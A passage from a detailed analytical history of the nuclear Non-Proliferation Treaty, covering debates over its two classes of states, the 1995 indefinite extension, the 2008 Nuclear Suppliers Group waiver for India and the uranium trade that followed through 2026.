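India and Pakistan belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, but only members that have joined the treaty issue the movement's statements on it. Those members call on the two countries to give up their nuclear weapons, accept inspectors everywhere and join the treaty "without any condition". They therefore accept the 1967 cut-off date, the rule that India found most offensive. India objected to having two classes of states at all, while most of the movement objects to how the nuclear-weapon states have behaved.

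Disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states would satisfy both positions. If the five keep their weapons, recognizing India as a nuclear-weapon state would reduce the inequality India complains of, but it would worsen the inequality for Indonesia or Egypt, because one more state would have privileges they lack.

### Nye's defence of inequality

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, made the best-known case for the treaty's two classes of states in *Foreign Policy* in 1985. He had helped design President Carter's non-proliferation policy, as he recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987). Nye accepted that the treaty was unequal, but he argued that the realistic alternative was a world in which many states had the bomb. That world would be more equal but more dangerous for everyone, including the states that now have no bomb. A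 country could therefore reasonably prefer the unequal treaty for its own safety.

In the article and in a book on nuclear ethics the following year, he made this defence conditional on how the nuclear powers behaved. They should keep the weapons only for deterrence and self-defence, and take special care never to need them. They should respect the security and independence of states without the bomb, and reduce the danger and their reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

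The political scientist Kenneth Waltz had already disputed Nye's premise in 1981, when he argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely because the new owners would deter one another. Nye's reasoning also supports keeping the number of nuclear powers small, but it does not explain why they should be these five, which qualified because of the date of their first nuclear test rather than their good conduct.

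A more practical difficulty is that nobody enforces the conditions. The five judge for themselves whether their weapons are purely defensive, and their motives are often mixed. Perkovich reported that French experts saw keeping their country's permanent seat on the Security Council as a core purpose of its arsenal. In *Nearing a Fork in the Road*, Graham and Shaw (1998) conceded that India had been partly right to accuse the nuclear powers of using the treaty to perpetuate a double standard. The admission carries some weight, given Graham's former post. They added that the more the United States relied on nuclear weapons to solve its problems, the harder it would be to persuade others to do without them.

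Perkovich also thought that arguments like Nye's underrated resentment. He wrote that nothing in politics "animates people as much as perceived inequity and unfairness", especially in former colonies. He predicted that India and Pakistan would not give up their weapons without equal treatment, and that many other countries would stop supporting an unequal system. He has been right about India and Pakistan. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving the treaty, so the wider loss of support has not led to many departures. Nye (2006), in *Nonproliferation After North Korea*, wrote that governments had slowed the spread of the bomb better than might be expected. That is evidence that unequal terms can last, though it does not show that the nuclear powers met Nye's conditions.

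### New members, 1991–1995

The treaty gained members quickly while these arguments continued. It had 141 parties at the end of 1990, according to VCDNP, and 178 by the conference of April 1995, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Some of the new parties were countries formed from the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and others had been the most important countries outside the treaty.

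South Africa had secretly built six bombs. President F.W. de Klerk ended the programme after he took office in 1989, when the war in Angola was winding down and his government wanted to end the country's isolation. Workers dismantled the bombs, and South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. De Klerk did not tell parliament that the weapons had existed until March 1993. Perkovich cites this secrecy as evidence that governments give up the bomb more easily when voters are not involved.

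Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. In May 1992 all three countries promised to join the treaty without nuclear weapons. Belarus joined in 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. Ukraine's parliament held out longer because it feared Russia and wanted guarantees and compensation.

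Ukraine joined the treaty on 5 December 1994. That day Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, which gave assurances that they would respect Ukraine's sovereignty and borders. Russia broke those assurances when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Nye (2022) cautioned against assuming that the warheads would have kept Ukraine safe, and argued that a strong non-proliferation system serves every country better than having its own arsenal. Still, a nuclear power had attacked a country that gave up nuclear weapons, which his 1985 conditions were meant to rule out. The attack also supports the movement's distrust of political assurances, although a binding treaty might not have restrained Russia either, since the invasion violated the UN Charter, which is itself a binding treaty.

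China joined in March 1992 and France that August, both as nuclear-weapon states, which allowed them to keep their arsenals. South Africa, by contrast, had to destroy its bombs to join. Article I now barred China and France from giving nuclear weapons to others, closing a gap that had worried India's V.C. Trivedi in 1967.

### The vote that Article X required

The 1995 conference had to decide how long the treaty should continue after its first 25 years. Under Article X(2) a majority of all parties would decide, which meant 90 of 178. The five had no veto, and the decision would bind the losing side too. The article allowed three outcomes:

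- The treaty could continue indefinitely, with no further vote.
- It could continue for one more fixed period, after which it would presumably end.
- It could continue for a series of fixed periods. Lawyers disagreed about whether each would follow automatically or require a new vote.

The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, with 175 parties present. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted an indefinite extension, as did their allies and many non-aligned states, according to the Acronym Institute. China and some of the non-aligned states appeared equally willing to accept a long fixed term. Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria and several others proposed 25-year periods. In its own paper, the Non-Aligned Movement named no length and asked only for a consensus decision based on a proper review of the treaty's record. Its foreign ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, during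 the conference but failed to agree on a common position.

President Clinton had committed the United States to "lead the charge" for a permanent treaty. Graham ran the American campaign, which tried to persuade every party to support indefinite extension without conditions. Washington also made some concessions, including dropping its demand in January 1995 for the right to withdraw easily from the future test-ban treaty after ten years. Graham and Shaw credit the campaign's success to appeals to each country's own security. That is a participant's account, and it leaves out the pressure that a small country may feel when the United States asks for its vote.

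A majority for permanence was likely but not certain. NonPro Archive's *The NPT Extension Conference* (2023) summarises a warning, from a paper written on the eve of the conference, that undecided southern states might switch to another option and that the voting procedure could matter. Indonesia and others wanted a secret ballot, which would have let governments vote against Washington without being seen to do so. Western states wanted an open vote. The conference never settled the question because it did not hold a vote.

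### South Africa and the package

South Africa did much to make a vote unnecessary. Nelson Mandela's government had been in office for less than a year, and the country had recently joined the Non-Aligned Movement. Its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, told the conference that South Africa supported indefinite extension. He also proposed stronger reviews and principles by which members could judge progress on disarmament. Graham and Shaw write that Mandela's stature and South Africa's record as the first country to dismantle a nuclear arsenal brought many African and other states into the majority. Indonesia then got the two proposals linked, so that members would use future reviews to check whether governments were keeping to the principles.

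By early May more than 100 countries had sponsored a Canadian resolution for indefinite extension, enough to pass it. The sponsors still preferred to avoid a vote, because dozens of governments might have opposed the resolution or abstained, and a treaty extended over their objections would have had less authority over them. The critics could no longer prevent the extension, but they could still ask for concessions in return for not contesting it.

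The president of the conference, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, combined the terms into three decisions, which the conference adopted without a vote on 11 May. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists these decisions alongside a separate resolution on the Middle East.

| Text | Main content |
|---|---|
| Decision 1, on the review process | A review conference every five years, without a majority having to request it, and preparatory meetings in the three years before each one |
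| Decision 2, on principles and objectives | A test-ban treaty no later than 1996; early negotiations to end production of fissile material for weapons; "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals; comprehensive safeguards as a condition of new nuclear supplies |
| Decision 3, on extension | The treaty continues indefinitely, because a majority supports this |
| Resolution on the Middle East | A call for every state in the region to join the treaty, and for a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction |

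Members have since disagreed about how these texts relate. Graham and Shaw describe the extension as "without conditions", while the Non-Aligned Movement calls the review process "an essential element of the package" on which the extension rested. Graham and Shaw have the better legal reading, because Decision 3 does not make the treaty's survival depend on the other texts, so a broken promise in Decision 2 does not end the treaty. The movement is right politically, since without the other texts there would have been a vote. Dhanapala said that the members had not given the nuclear powers "a carte blanche" to keep their monopoly for ever.

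### The price of Arab consent

Egypt and other Arab states had a particular reason to resist a permanent treaty. All of Israel's neighbours had joined but Israel had not, and indefinite extension would bind the Arab states for good while leaving Israel outside. They submitted a draft resolution that named Israel and called on it to join. The United States would not accept this.

As a compromise, the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution that did not name Israel. It noted with concern that the region still had nuclear facilities without safeguards, and called on all Middle Eastern states that had not joined the treaty to do so. It also asked all parties, especially the nuclear-weapon states, to help establish the proposed zone. After that, the Arab states did not insist on a vote on the extension.

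Arab governments cared more about American sponsorship of the resolution than about its wording. The United States had protected Israel's silence about its weapons since 1969, but it now sponsored a text that plainly applied to Israel. However, the resolution set no deadline and did not say what would happen if Israel refused. The Non-Aligned Movement still calls it "an integral and essential part" of the 1995 package, but Israel remains outside the treaty and the zone has not been established.

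### Did permanence cost them their leverage?

Critics of the 1995 decision say that non-nuclear-weapon states gave up their only real leverage over the five nuclear powers. Until then, the five knew that they would need a majority of the members to extend the treaty. In the months before the vote, the Security Council adopted resolution 984 and the United States made its concession on the test ban, which suggests that this leverage mattered. The only promise in the package with a deadline produced a result on time, when the UN General Assembly adopted the test-ban treaty in September 1996. That treaty is still not in force, and the promises without deadlines have fared worse.

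The earlier record is less favourable to the critics. The vote had been scheduled since 1970, yet the world's nuclear arsenals grew until 1986, and the large cuts that followed owed far more to the end of the Cold War than to the approaching conference. The threat to let the treaty lapse was also hard to believe. The five nuclear-weapon states would have kept their weapons, while countries without any would have lost the ban on their neighbours acquiring them. Egypt would still have faced Israel's arsenal, and would also have had to worry about Iran, Iraq and Libya, which the treaty would no longer have restrained.

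Non-nuclear-weapon states kept some means of pressure. They can refuse new duties, as the movement does over inspection, leave the treaty, or make rules without the five nuclear-weapon states. The movement notes that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members, entered into force in 2021, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

By extending the treaty permanently, the states without nuclear weapons gave up a future vote that the five nuclear powers could not block. In 1995 a majority could have settled the treaty's future against the wishes of all five, whereas review conferences try to agree by consensus, so a single government can prevent a result. The 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document (Hossain 2026, *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife*). If the members had chosen renewable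 periods of 25 years with a vote each time, the next vote would have come in 2020, shortly before New START was due to expire. The states without nuclear weapons might have extracted another set of promises then, though nothing in the treaty would have made the five keep them.

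## The 2008 waiver that opened nuclear trade to India

In 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Warsaw and adopted the rule that did most to isolate India. Its members agreed to sell reactors, fuel and other nuclear items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state had comprehensive safeguards. India would not let inspectors into the plants that made plutonium for its bombs, so the rule closed almost the whole market to it.

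The rule had exceptions for safety assistance and for agreements signed before 1992. Russia supplied fuel to two reactors at Tarapur from 2001, stopped in December 2004 because other members objected, and agreed in 2006 to resume by invoking the safety exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Most Indian reactors had to run on uranium from India's own mines, which did not produce enough. *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (2007), a report from the American government laboratory PNNL, describes reactors running increasingly below capacity for lack of fuel. In July 2005 an official close to India's prime minister told the BBC, "The truth is we were desperate," and said the country had enough fuel only until the end of 2006.

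### Three years of negotiation

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would try to change its own laws and the exporters' rules so that India could buy civil nuclear technology. In return, India agreed to open its civil facilities to inspectors and made several promises about nuclear tests and exports, most of which repeated existing policy.

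Washington's motive was largely strategic. The Arms Control Association reported an American official's statement that the goal of an earlier partnership accord, signed in January 2004, was "to help India become a major world power in the 21st century". Some members of Congress shared that goal but objected to pursuing it through nuclear trade. Representative Jim Leach suggested supporting India for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council instead. Nicholas Burns of the State Department answered that India itself had made nuclear trade the central issue.

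India then had to decide which facilities were civil. The two governments agreed in March 2006 on a separation plan that covered 22 power reactors operating or under construction.

| | Open to IAEA inspectors | Closed to them |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 14: six already under safeguards and eight more by 2014 | 8 |
| Plutonium and enrichment | One reprocessing plant, when it handles safeguarded fuel | Other reprocessing plants and all enrichment plants |
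| Other reactors | None of those used for weapons | CIRUS and Dhruva, which made plutonium for bombs, and the fast breeder reactors |
| Future power reactors | Those India calls civil | Those India does not |

India decided which of its nuclear facilities to open to international inspection. It kept some closed only because they stood inside larger complexes of military importance, and the eight power reactors it kept closed would continue to supply electricity to the public.

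Since 1978, American law had barred significant nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states without comprehensive safeguards. The Hyde Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006, let the president waive that requirement for India once seven conditions were met, including a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and a consensus decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The act still required American exports to stop if India tested another bomb, and it still barred American companies from selling India nearly all technology for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

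In July 2007 the United States and India announced the text of their bilateral agreement. Either side could end it on a year's notice, and the United States could then demand its material back. The text did not mention nuclear tests, but it committed the United States to support an Indian fuel reserve against supply interruptions "over the lifetime of India's reactors".

The deal almost brought down Manmohan Singh's government, which depended on Communist and other left-wing parties that saw the deal as a step towards an alliance with Washington. Those parties withdrew their support in July 2008, when Singh took the safeguards agreement to the IAEA. He narrowly won a confidence vote on 22 July, and the IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August.

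The safeguards agreement covers the facilities that India lists and the nuclear items it imports. Its preamble says that India may take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop. Critics feared that these measures might include removing reactors from inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the board that the agreement's specific clauses on termination overrode its preamble.

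### Resistance in Vienna

The United States submitted its draft waiver on 6 August to Germany, which chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) that year. At the first meeting, on 21 and 22 August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland presented a joint statement, published in full in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'* (Varadarajan, 2008). The six wanted civil nuclear trade with India to end if it tested again, and they wanted a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology, but they did not oppose the trade as such. According to WILPF, almost half of the NSG's 45 members proposed changes to the draft, about 50 in all.

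The six pointed out that their amendments drew on UN Security Council resolutions and on laws that members of the group already had. One of those laws was the Hyde Act, so the Bush administration was resisting, on behalf of other exporters, much the same conditions that Congress had imposed on American companies. India had demanded a "clean" exemption, and its government, which had just survived a confidence vote, could hardly accept less.

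The second meeting opened on 4 September and ran a day over schedule. Seven countries still objected at the end of the first day, according to *NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008). On 5 September India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement repeating that India would continue its voluntary moratorium on tests, would not use nuclear weapons first, and would not spread sensitive technology. Varadarajan reported in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* that a European diplomat called this the turning point. The Congressional Research Service notes that Mukherjee's statement contained no new commitment. The day before he issued it, a spokesman for the governing Congress party had said India was ready to test "a hundred times" if its national interest required it. The statement probably mattered because it gave reluctant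 governments something to cite at home.

The delegates broke into small groups on 5 September to work on the remaining disputes. American diplomats took each new passage to the Indians, who accepted, changed or rejected it. India did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, yet it approved the final draft shortly before 11:30 that night, while Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and China had still not agreed. China's delegates gave no specific objection and said they needed clearance from Beijing. China had reportedly preferred general criteria, which might have allowed its ally Pakistan to qualify, to an exception for India alone.

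American and Indian leaders spent the night lobbying the four governments one at a time. Bush reportedly spoke to China's president, Hu Jintao. A senior Indian official told Varadarajan that the four were a problem only as long as they stayed together, and that "none of them wanted to be the last man standing". The official said China gave way first and New Zealand last. In Srivastava's account, New Zealand accepted earlier, and Austria and Ireland were the last to object.

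The group adopted the waiver by consensus on 6 September. One European diplomat said that several governments had been "leaned on at the highest levels". Another described "complete silence" after the decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. The reluctant governments got two assurances that are not in the waiver itself: no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology, and members would consider whether India was keeping its promises before approving a sale.

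### What the waiver says

The waiver takes up less than two pages in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), the version that the IAEA circulated to its members. It first notes seven steps that India has "voluntarily taken":

- separating its civil facilities from its military ones in stages, and declaring the civil ones to the IAEA
- concluding a safeguards agreement for those civil facilities
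- promising to sign an additional protocol for them
- not selling enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it, and supporting efforts to limit its spread
- setting up effective national export controls
- bringing its export rules into line with the group's and promising to follow the group's guidelines
- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests, and being ready to work towards a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons

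Only the first three commitments opened anything to inspectors, and none of the seven limited India's arsenal. Under the last, India is to support a treaty banning further production of bomb material, but it can keep producing the material until such a treaty exists.

The waiver then lifts the 1992 rule for India. Members may sell India "trigger list" items, meaning material and equipment made especially for nuclear use, and dual-use goods, which also have other industrial uses. Every sale must be for peaceful purposes and for a civil facility under IAEA safeguards. The waiver does not require any government to sell.

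The United States had weakened its own proposal before the meetings began. Its draft of March 2006 allowed sales only while the seller was satisfied that India continued "to fully meet" its commitments. India objected, and the August 2008 draft omitted the clause, as Kimball (2008) pointed out in *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association and was among the deal's most persistent critics. The table compares the August draft with the text that the group adopted.

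| Subject | US draft of August | Text adopted on 6 September |
|---|---|---|
| Link to India's promises | Members grant the exemption "in view of" them | Members grant it "based on" them, "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008" |
| Which facilities are civil | India will file a declaration | India will file one that follows its published separation plan |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | The group's other guidelines apply | The same, but the text names the guidelines that urge "restraint" |
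| Reporting | None | Members tell one another about approved sales at each plenary meeting |
| If something goes wrong | Members consult "through regular channels" | Any member can call for consultations; members then meet and act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines |
| Future changes to the guidelines | India's "participation" in decisions would help it follow them | The chair consults India, which has no part in the decision |

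Outlook India's *The New US Proposal*, the revised draft that Washington brought to the September meeting, already contained several of these changes, including the words "based on", the reporting duty and the reference to paragraph 16. The September talks added Mukherjee's statement, the duty to meet, and the words on enrichment and reprocessing. The last of these made no practical difference, because the August draft already required sales to satisfy all the other guidelines, which discourage exports for enrichment and reprocessing without banning them.

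Argentina and Brazil obtained another phrase, "without prejudice to national positions". They wanted their own enrichment programmes and would not endorse the idea that restricting the technology prevents proliferation. Indian officials welcomed the phrase because they thought it weakened the link between India's promises and the exemption.

The Carnegie Endowment counted about a dozen changes and called them superficial. That is fair on tests and enrichment, the two subjects the six governments cared about most, but less fair on reporting and on India's role in the group's decisions. The August draft would have given India, a non-member, more influence over those decisions than it got.

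### If India tests again

The waiver mentions nuclear testing only when it lists India's moratorium among the steps the country had taken. Its consultation clause tells members to consult if unspecified "circumstances" arise and refers them to paragraph 16 of the guidelines. That paragraph names the explosion of a nuclear device as a reason to consult and lists possible joint responses, including cutting off supplies. But the group decides by consensus, so a single member with reactors to sell could block a joint cut-off.

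Several governments tried to settle by declaration whether trade would end if India tested a nuclear weapon. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" after a test, and Japan said that ending trade would be the logical consequence. For India's government, Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, called it "a clean waiver". Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, concluded that either India or the suppliers were wrong, since India thought it had secured its supplies even if it tested, while the suppliers thought they had kept the option of isolating it.

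As India argued, nothing in the waiver's text automatically cuts off trade if it tests a nuclear weapon, but the suppliers were also right that each of them can stop selling whenever it likes. How much a test would harm India therefore depends on who its main suppliers are at the time and how much fuel it has stored. Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign secretary, said in February 2008 that India was entitled to a reserve large enough to last its reactors' lifetime. Under the Hyde Act, a reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", which is presumably much less.

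American law is stricter than the waiver because it ends nuclear exports after a test unless the president intervenes. In January 2008 the Bush administration told Congress that its fuel promises were not meant to "insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". The administration asked for this statement to stay confidential, but Howard Berman, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, released it on 2 September, two days before the decisive meeting in Vienna. Manmohan Singh's opponents accused him of misleading the country.

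Congress then set aside the 30-day waiting period in its own law, and the House approved the bilateral agreement on 27 September by 298 votes to 117. Berman had warned in August that Congress could not consider the agreement outside existing law if the waiver left out the Hyde Act's conditions, but he changed his position after the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, promised to seek a ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the NPT. The suppliers adopted that ban in 2011. The Senate approved the agreement on 1 October by 86 votes to 13, after rejecting an amendment restating that trade would end after a nuclear test. The amendment's opponents thought existing law was clear enough. Bush signed the legislation on 8 October, the two governments signed the agreement on 10 October, and it entered into force on 6 December 2008. India has not tested since 1998,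 so nobody has had to apply the consultation clause.

### What supporters thought the world would gain

Supporters of the waiver argued that exclusion had failed to disarm India in 34 years, so it made sense to end it in return for whatever India would concede. Srivastava, a specialist in export controls, called asking India to join the NPT "a dead end", because India would not give up its weapons and the treaty's members could not realistically amend the treaty to admit it as a nuclear-weapon state. He expected inspectors eventually to cover about 90 per cent of India's facilities, because he assumed that all new power reactors would be civil. The plan lets India decide whether a new reactor is civil, although any reactor that uses foreign fuel or equipment has to be under safeguards.

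Inspecting more reactors is less useful than the percentage suggests. India openly makes nuclear weapons in plants that inspectors do not visit, so safeguards mainly check that foreign fuel and equipment stay in civil use. Safeguards also keep eight more reactors from making plutonium for weapons, which is a real gain, but India kept another eight that could do so outside safeguards. India's additional protocol adds little because it omits most of the standard version and requires India only to report its nuclear exports.

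India's promises on exports matter more because the network run by Pakistan's A.Q. Khan had been exposed only eighteen months before the joint statement. India passed a stricter export law in 2005 and formally accepted the suppliers' guidelines two days after the waiver. Its record was good, with some lapses. The United States had imposed sanctions on two Indian nuclear scientists in 2004 over dealings with Iran, and the analyst David Albright reported that India's own purchasing practices had exposed centrifuge designs. Critics had a better objection, which was that India was already following most of the policies it promised. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, told Congress that several of its pledges were "simply reaffirmations of existing positions".

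The energy argument was strong for India's existing reactors, which lacked fuel, but weaker for the wider economy, since nuclear power made up under 3 per cent of the country's generating capacity. The Indian commentator Brahma Chellaney thought India would do better with cleaner coal and renewable energy. India still needs foreign fuel, however, and imports about 800 tonnes of uranium a year for 14 reactors under safeguards, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank.

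### A reward for staying out

Critics saw the waiver as a reward for refusing to join the treaty. Cirincione wrote in *The very dangerous nuclear deal with India* that India had received all the privileges of a recognised nuclear-weapon state "but with none of the responsibilities". The treaty's bargain looked especially poor to countries such as South Africa or Ukraine, which had given up nuclear weapons to join and had accepted inspectors at all their nuclear sites. India could now keep its bombs and still buy most of the same civil technology.

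Cirincione exaggerated slightly. The waiver gave India no legal status and no vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and India took on some duties. Rice told Congress that the United States did not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state, and ElBaradei also thought the deal left India's status unchanged. But Manmohan Singh had told India's parliament in August 2006 that in important respects the country would be "very much on par with the five Nuclear Weapon States". In practice he was closer to the truth than Rice, because India could now choose which of its facilities to open to inspectors, a privilege that only the five had enjoyed. After the vote, Singh welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008).

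Perkovich (2005) had already written in *Faulty Promises* that Washington wanted the world to accept India as a responsible owner of nuclear weapons. Supporters answered that India had earned this acceptance by not selling nuclear technology. That is a reason to treat India better than Pakistan, but it does not explain to Brazil or Egypt why a country that stayed out of the treaty and behaved well should keep its weapons when a country that joined and behaved equally well may not have any.

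### How much uranium did imports free?

The most technical objection was that foreign fuel would help India build bombs even if inspectors accounted for every gram of it. Each tonne that India imported for a civil reactor would free a tonne from its own mines, which it could use for weapons. K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, had recommended this in December 2005, urging India to classify as many reactors as possible as civil, run them on imported uranium, and "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapon-grade plutonium production".

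*Atoms for War?* (Tellis, 2006) is the fullest reply. Ashley Tellis, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment who supported the deal, estimated how much natural uranium each Indian reactor needed. The table groups his estimates for the reactors that ran on Indian uranium in 2006, assuming they operated at 73 per cent of capacity. The figure for the mines comes from *Impact Of The U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal On India's Fissile Production Capacity* (Kimball, 2006).

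| | Tonnes of uranium a year |
|---|---|
| Seven power reactors that India would open to inspectors | 209 |
| Six power reactors that India would keep closed | 269 |
| CIRUS and Dhruva, the weapons reactors | 31–38 |
| **Total needed** | **509–516** |
| **Mined in India** | **about 300** |

India was covering the gap from old stocks, which would run out. Once imports fuelled the reactors open to inspectors, India would need only 300 to 307 tonnes of its own uranium a year, almost exactly what it mined. On these figures, imports would at first have ended a shortage without creating a surplus for weapons. They would still have helped the weapons programme, because India would no longer have had to choose between plutonium and electricity. But CIRUS and Dhruva used only about 7 per cent of the uranium, so a determined government could have kept them fuelled without imports by giving up a modest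 amount of electricity.

The critics' larger fear was that India would use some of its power reactors closed to inspectors to make plutonium for weapons. Kimball warned that India's annual plutonium output could rise from enough for six to ten bombs to enough for several dozen. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) also examined how imports could make this possible.

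Imports would save India enough uranium to run one of its standard 220-megawatt reactors entirely for weapons. Producing weapons plutonium takes far more uranium than making electricity, because the fuel has to come out of the reactor early, before other forms of plutonium build up in it. By Tellis's figures, one of these reactors needs about 30 tonnes of uranium a year to make electricity. Run entirely for weapons, it would need about 203 tonnes and would produce some 178 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 30 bombs a year at six kilograms each. The additional 173 tonnes or so is less than the 209 that imports would save.

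But India would have had to take that uranium from its other closed power reactors or open new mines. Tellis adds that nearly seven times as much fuel would have to pass through refuelling machines that often broke down in normal use. India could avoid some of this by using only part of each reactor for weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Atoms for War* (2006), a summary of his report, estimates that using a quarter of the core in all eight closed reactors would produce enough plutonium for more than 2,000 bombs over the reactors' remaining lives.

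Tellis meant this number to reassure. He argued that India could build a huge arsenal without importing anything, because these eight reactors and the weapons reactors together would need at most 30,212 tonnes of uranium, and India could confidently expect to recover about 41,000 tonnes. India had built far fewer bombs than that would allow, so he concluded that its restraint must have been a choice. In the National Review (2006), Henry Sokolski, who had first raised the objection, answered that uranium has to be mined and milled before it can be used as fuel. India produced only about 300 tonnes a year, at roughly five times the cost of buying it abroad. At that rate, extracting even the lowest estimate for the quarter-core plan, 20,903 tonnes, would take about 70 years.

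Sokolski was right about the shortage in 2006. Tellis had conceded it but expected new mines and mills to end it within several years. Tellis was more accurate about what India would do. He put its 2006 stockpile at 65 to 91 weapons, and the estimate of about 190 for January 2026 implies growth of five or six weapons a year, which is roughly the rate he reported before the deal and far below several dozen a year.

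### Was the waiver lawful?

The waiver is easiest to reconcile with Article III(2) of the treaty. That article requires safeguards only on the items sold, and the waiver allows sales only to facilities under safeguards.

The waiver is harder to reconcile with Article I, which forbids the five nuclear-weapon states "in any way to assist" a non-nuclear-weapon state such as India to make nuclear weapons. Kimball argued that freeing Indian uranium for bombs would break this commitment. He attributed the commitment to the suppliers in general, but Article I binds only the five, so it could not stop Canada or Kazakhstan from selling India uranium.

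On the obligations of the five nuclear-weapon states, Tellis replied that Article III(2) would make little sense if selling fuel under safeguards counted as assistance with weapons. Several governments had fuelled Indian reactors on this basis before and after 1974, and no serious lawyer had accused them of breaking Article I. He also argued that selling India oil or coal technology would free resources for weapons too. The comparison with oil is strained, because India's weapons reactors and power stations competed for the same uranium. But the treaty's wording and decades of practice support his main point. The Congressional Research Service was more sceptical and stressed that India's intentions were irrelevant to whether the United States was complying, but it did not conclude that the deal violated the treaty.

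The waiver conflicted most clearly with the 1995 package that made the treaty permanent, in which members agreed that new nuclear supplies should require comprehensive safeguards. They repeated this at the 2000 review conference, where the American ambassador raised the question of relaxing the principle for India and Pakistan and said, "The answer from NPT parties is clearly no." Supporters of the waiver could reply that these were political commitments, which do not bind a government as the treaty does. But the five nuclear-weapon states had offered the package to win a permanent treaty, and the other members could not undo that permanence. All 45 governments that adopted the waiver belonged to the NPT, and they made the exception without asking the more than 140 other members.

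## What followed the waiver, 2008–2026

French uranium reached India by March 2009, within seven months of the waiver. Russia and Kazakhstan followed, and the three countries had delivered about 1,900 tonnes by March 2012, according to figures the Indian government gave the Lok Sabha, parliament's lower house. The fuel shortage had been severe. Glaser and Mian (2008), in *Fissile Material Stockpiles and Production, 2008*, calculated that India's heavy-water reactors ran at only 44 per cent of capacity in 2007–08. The state nuclear company's reactors reached 61 per cent in 2009–10 and 79 per cent two years later. As the waiver's supporters had predicted, imports kept India's existing reactors running.

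India imported about 18,840 tonnes of uranium between 2008 and March 2025, according to Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. That averages about 1,100 tonnes a year, more than three times what Indian mines produced in 2006. Electricity from imported fuel rose about tenfold, from 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 to 39.2 billion in 2024–25. Some of that increase came from reactors that switched from Indian to imported uranium once they were under safeguards, so the tenfold rise overstates how much extra power the waiver brought.

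India now has civil nuclear agreements with 18 countries, according to the government's Press Information Bureau in *India-Australia Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). One of them is Canada, which cut off nuclear cooperation with India after its 1974 test. In March 2026 the Canadian company Cameco agreed to supply India with nearly 22 million pounds of uranium concentrate, containing roughly 8,500 tonnes of uranium, between 2027 and 2035, as World Nuclear News reported in *Cameco and India sign new uranium supply agreement*.

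Australia took longer, signing an agreement with India in 2014 but settling the arrangements for exporting uranium only in July 2026. One difficulty was the Treaty of Rarotonga, which makes the South Pacific a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The treaty lets members sell nuclear material only to countries with the safeguards that the NPT requires, as Davenport (2026) explains in *Australia Clears Path to Export Uranium to India*. Critics argued that India's safeguards do not meet that test because they cover only certain civil facilities. The treaty's wording supports them, since the NPT requires comprehensive safeguards. Australia relies instead on procedures for tracking its uranium inside India, but neither government has explained how the procedures will work. Namibia agreed to supply India in 2009 but has sold it nothing because of a similar African treaty, according to Parekh (2026) in *India's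 Quest for Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*.

### Why the foreign reactors did not come

In September 2008 India told Washington that it intended to buy American reactors with a total capacity of at least 10,000 megawatts. By the mid-2010s it was planning twelve large reactors, six American ones at Kovvada and six French ones at Jaitapur, but construction has not started on any of them.

The only foreign-designed power reactors that have started up in India since the waiver are two Russian ones at Kudankulam, according to an official list from the Press Information Bureau (2025). India would probably have got these without the waiver, because they come from a Soviet deal that predates the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule on comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA signed a safeguards agreement for that deal in 1988. Russia is building four more reactors at Kudankulam, and those sales needed the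 waiver.

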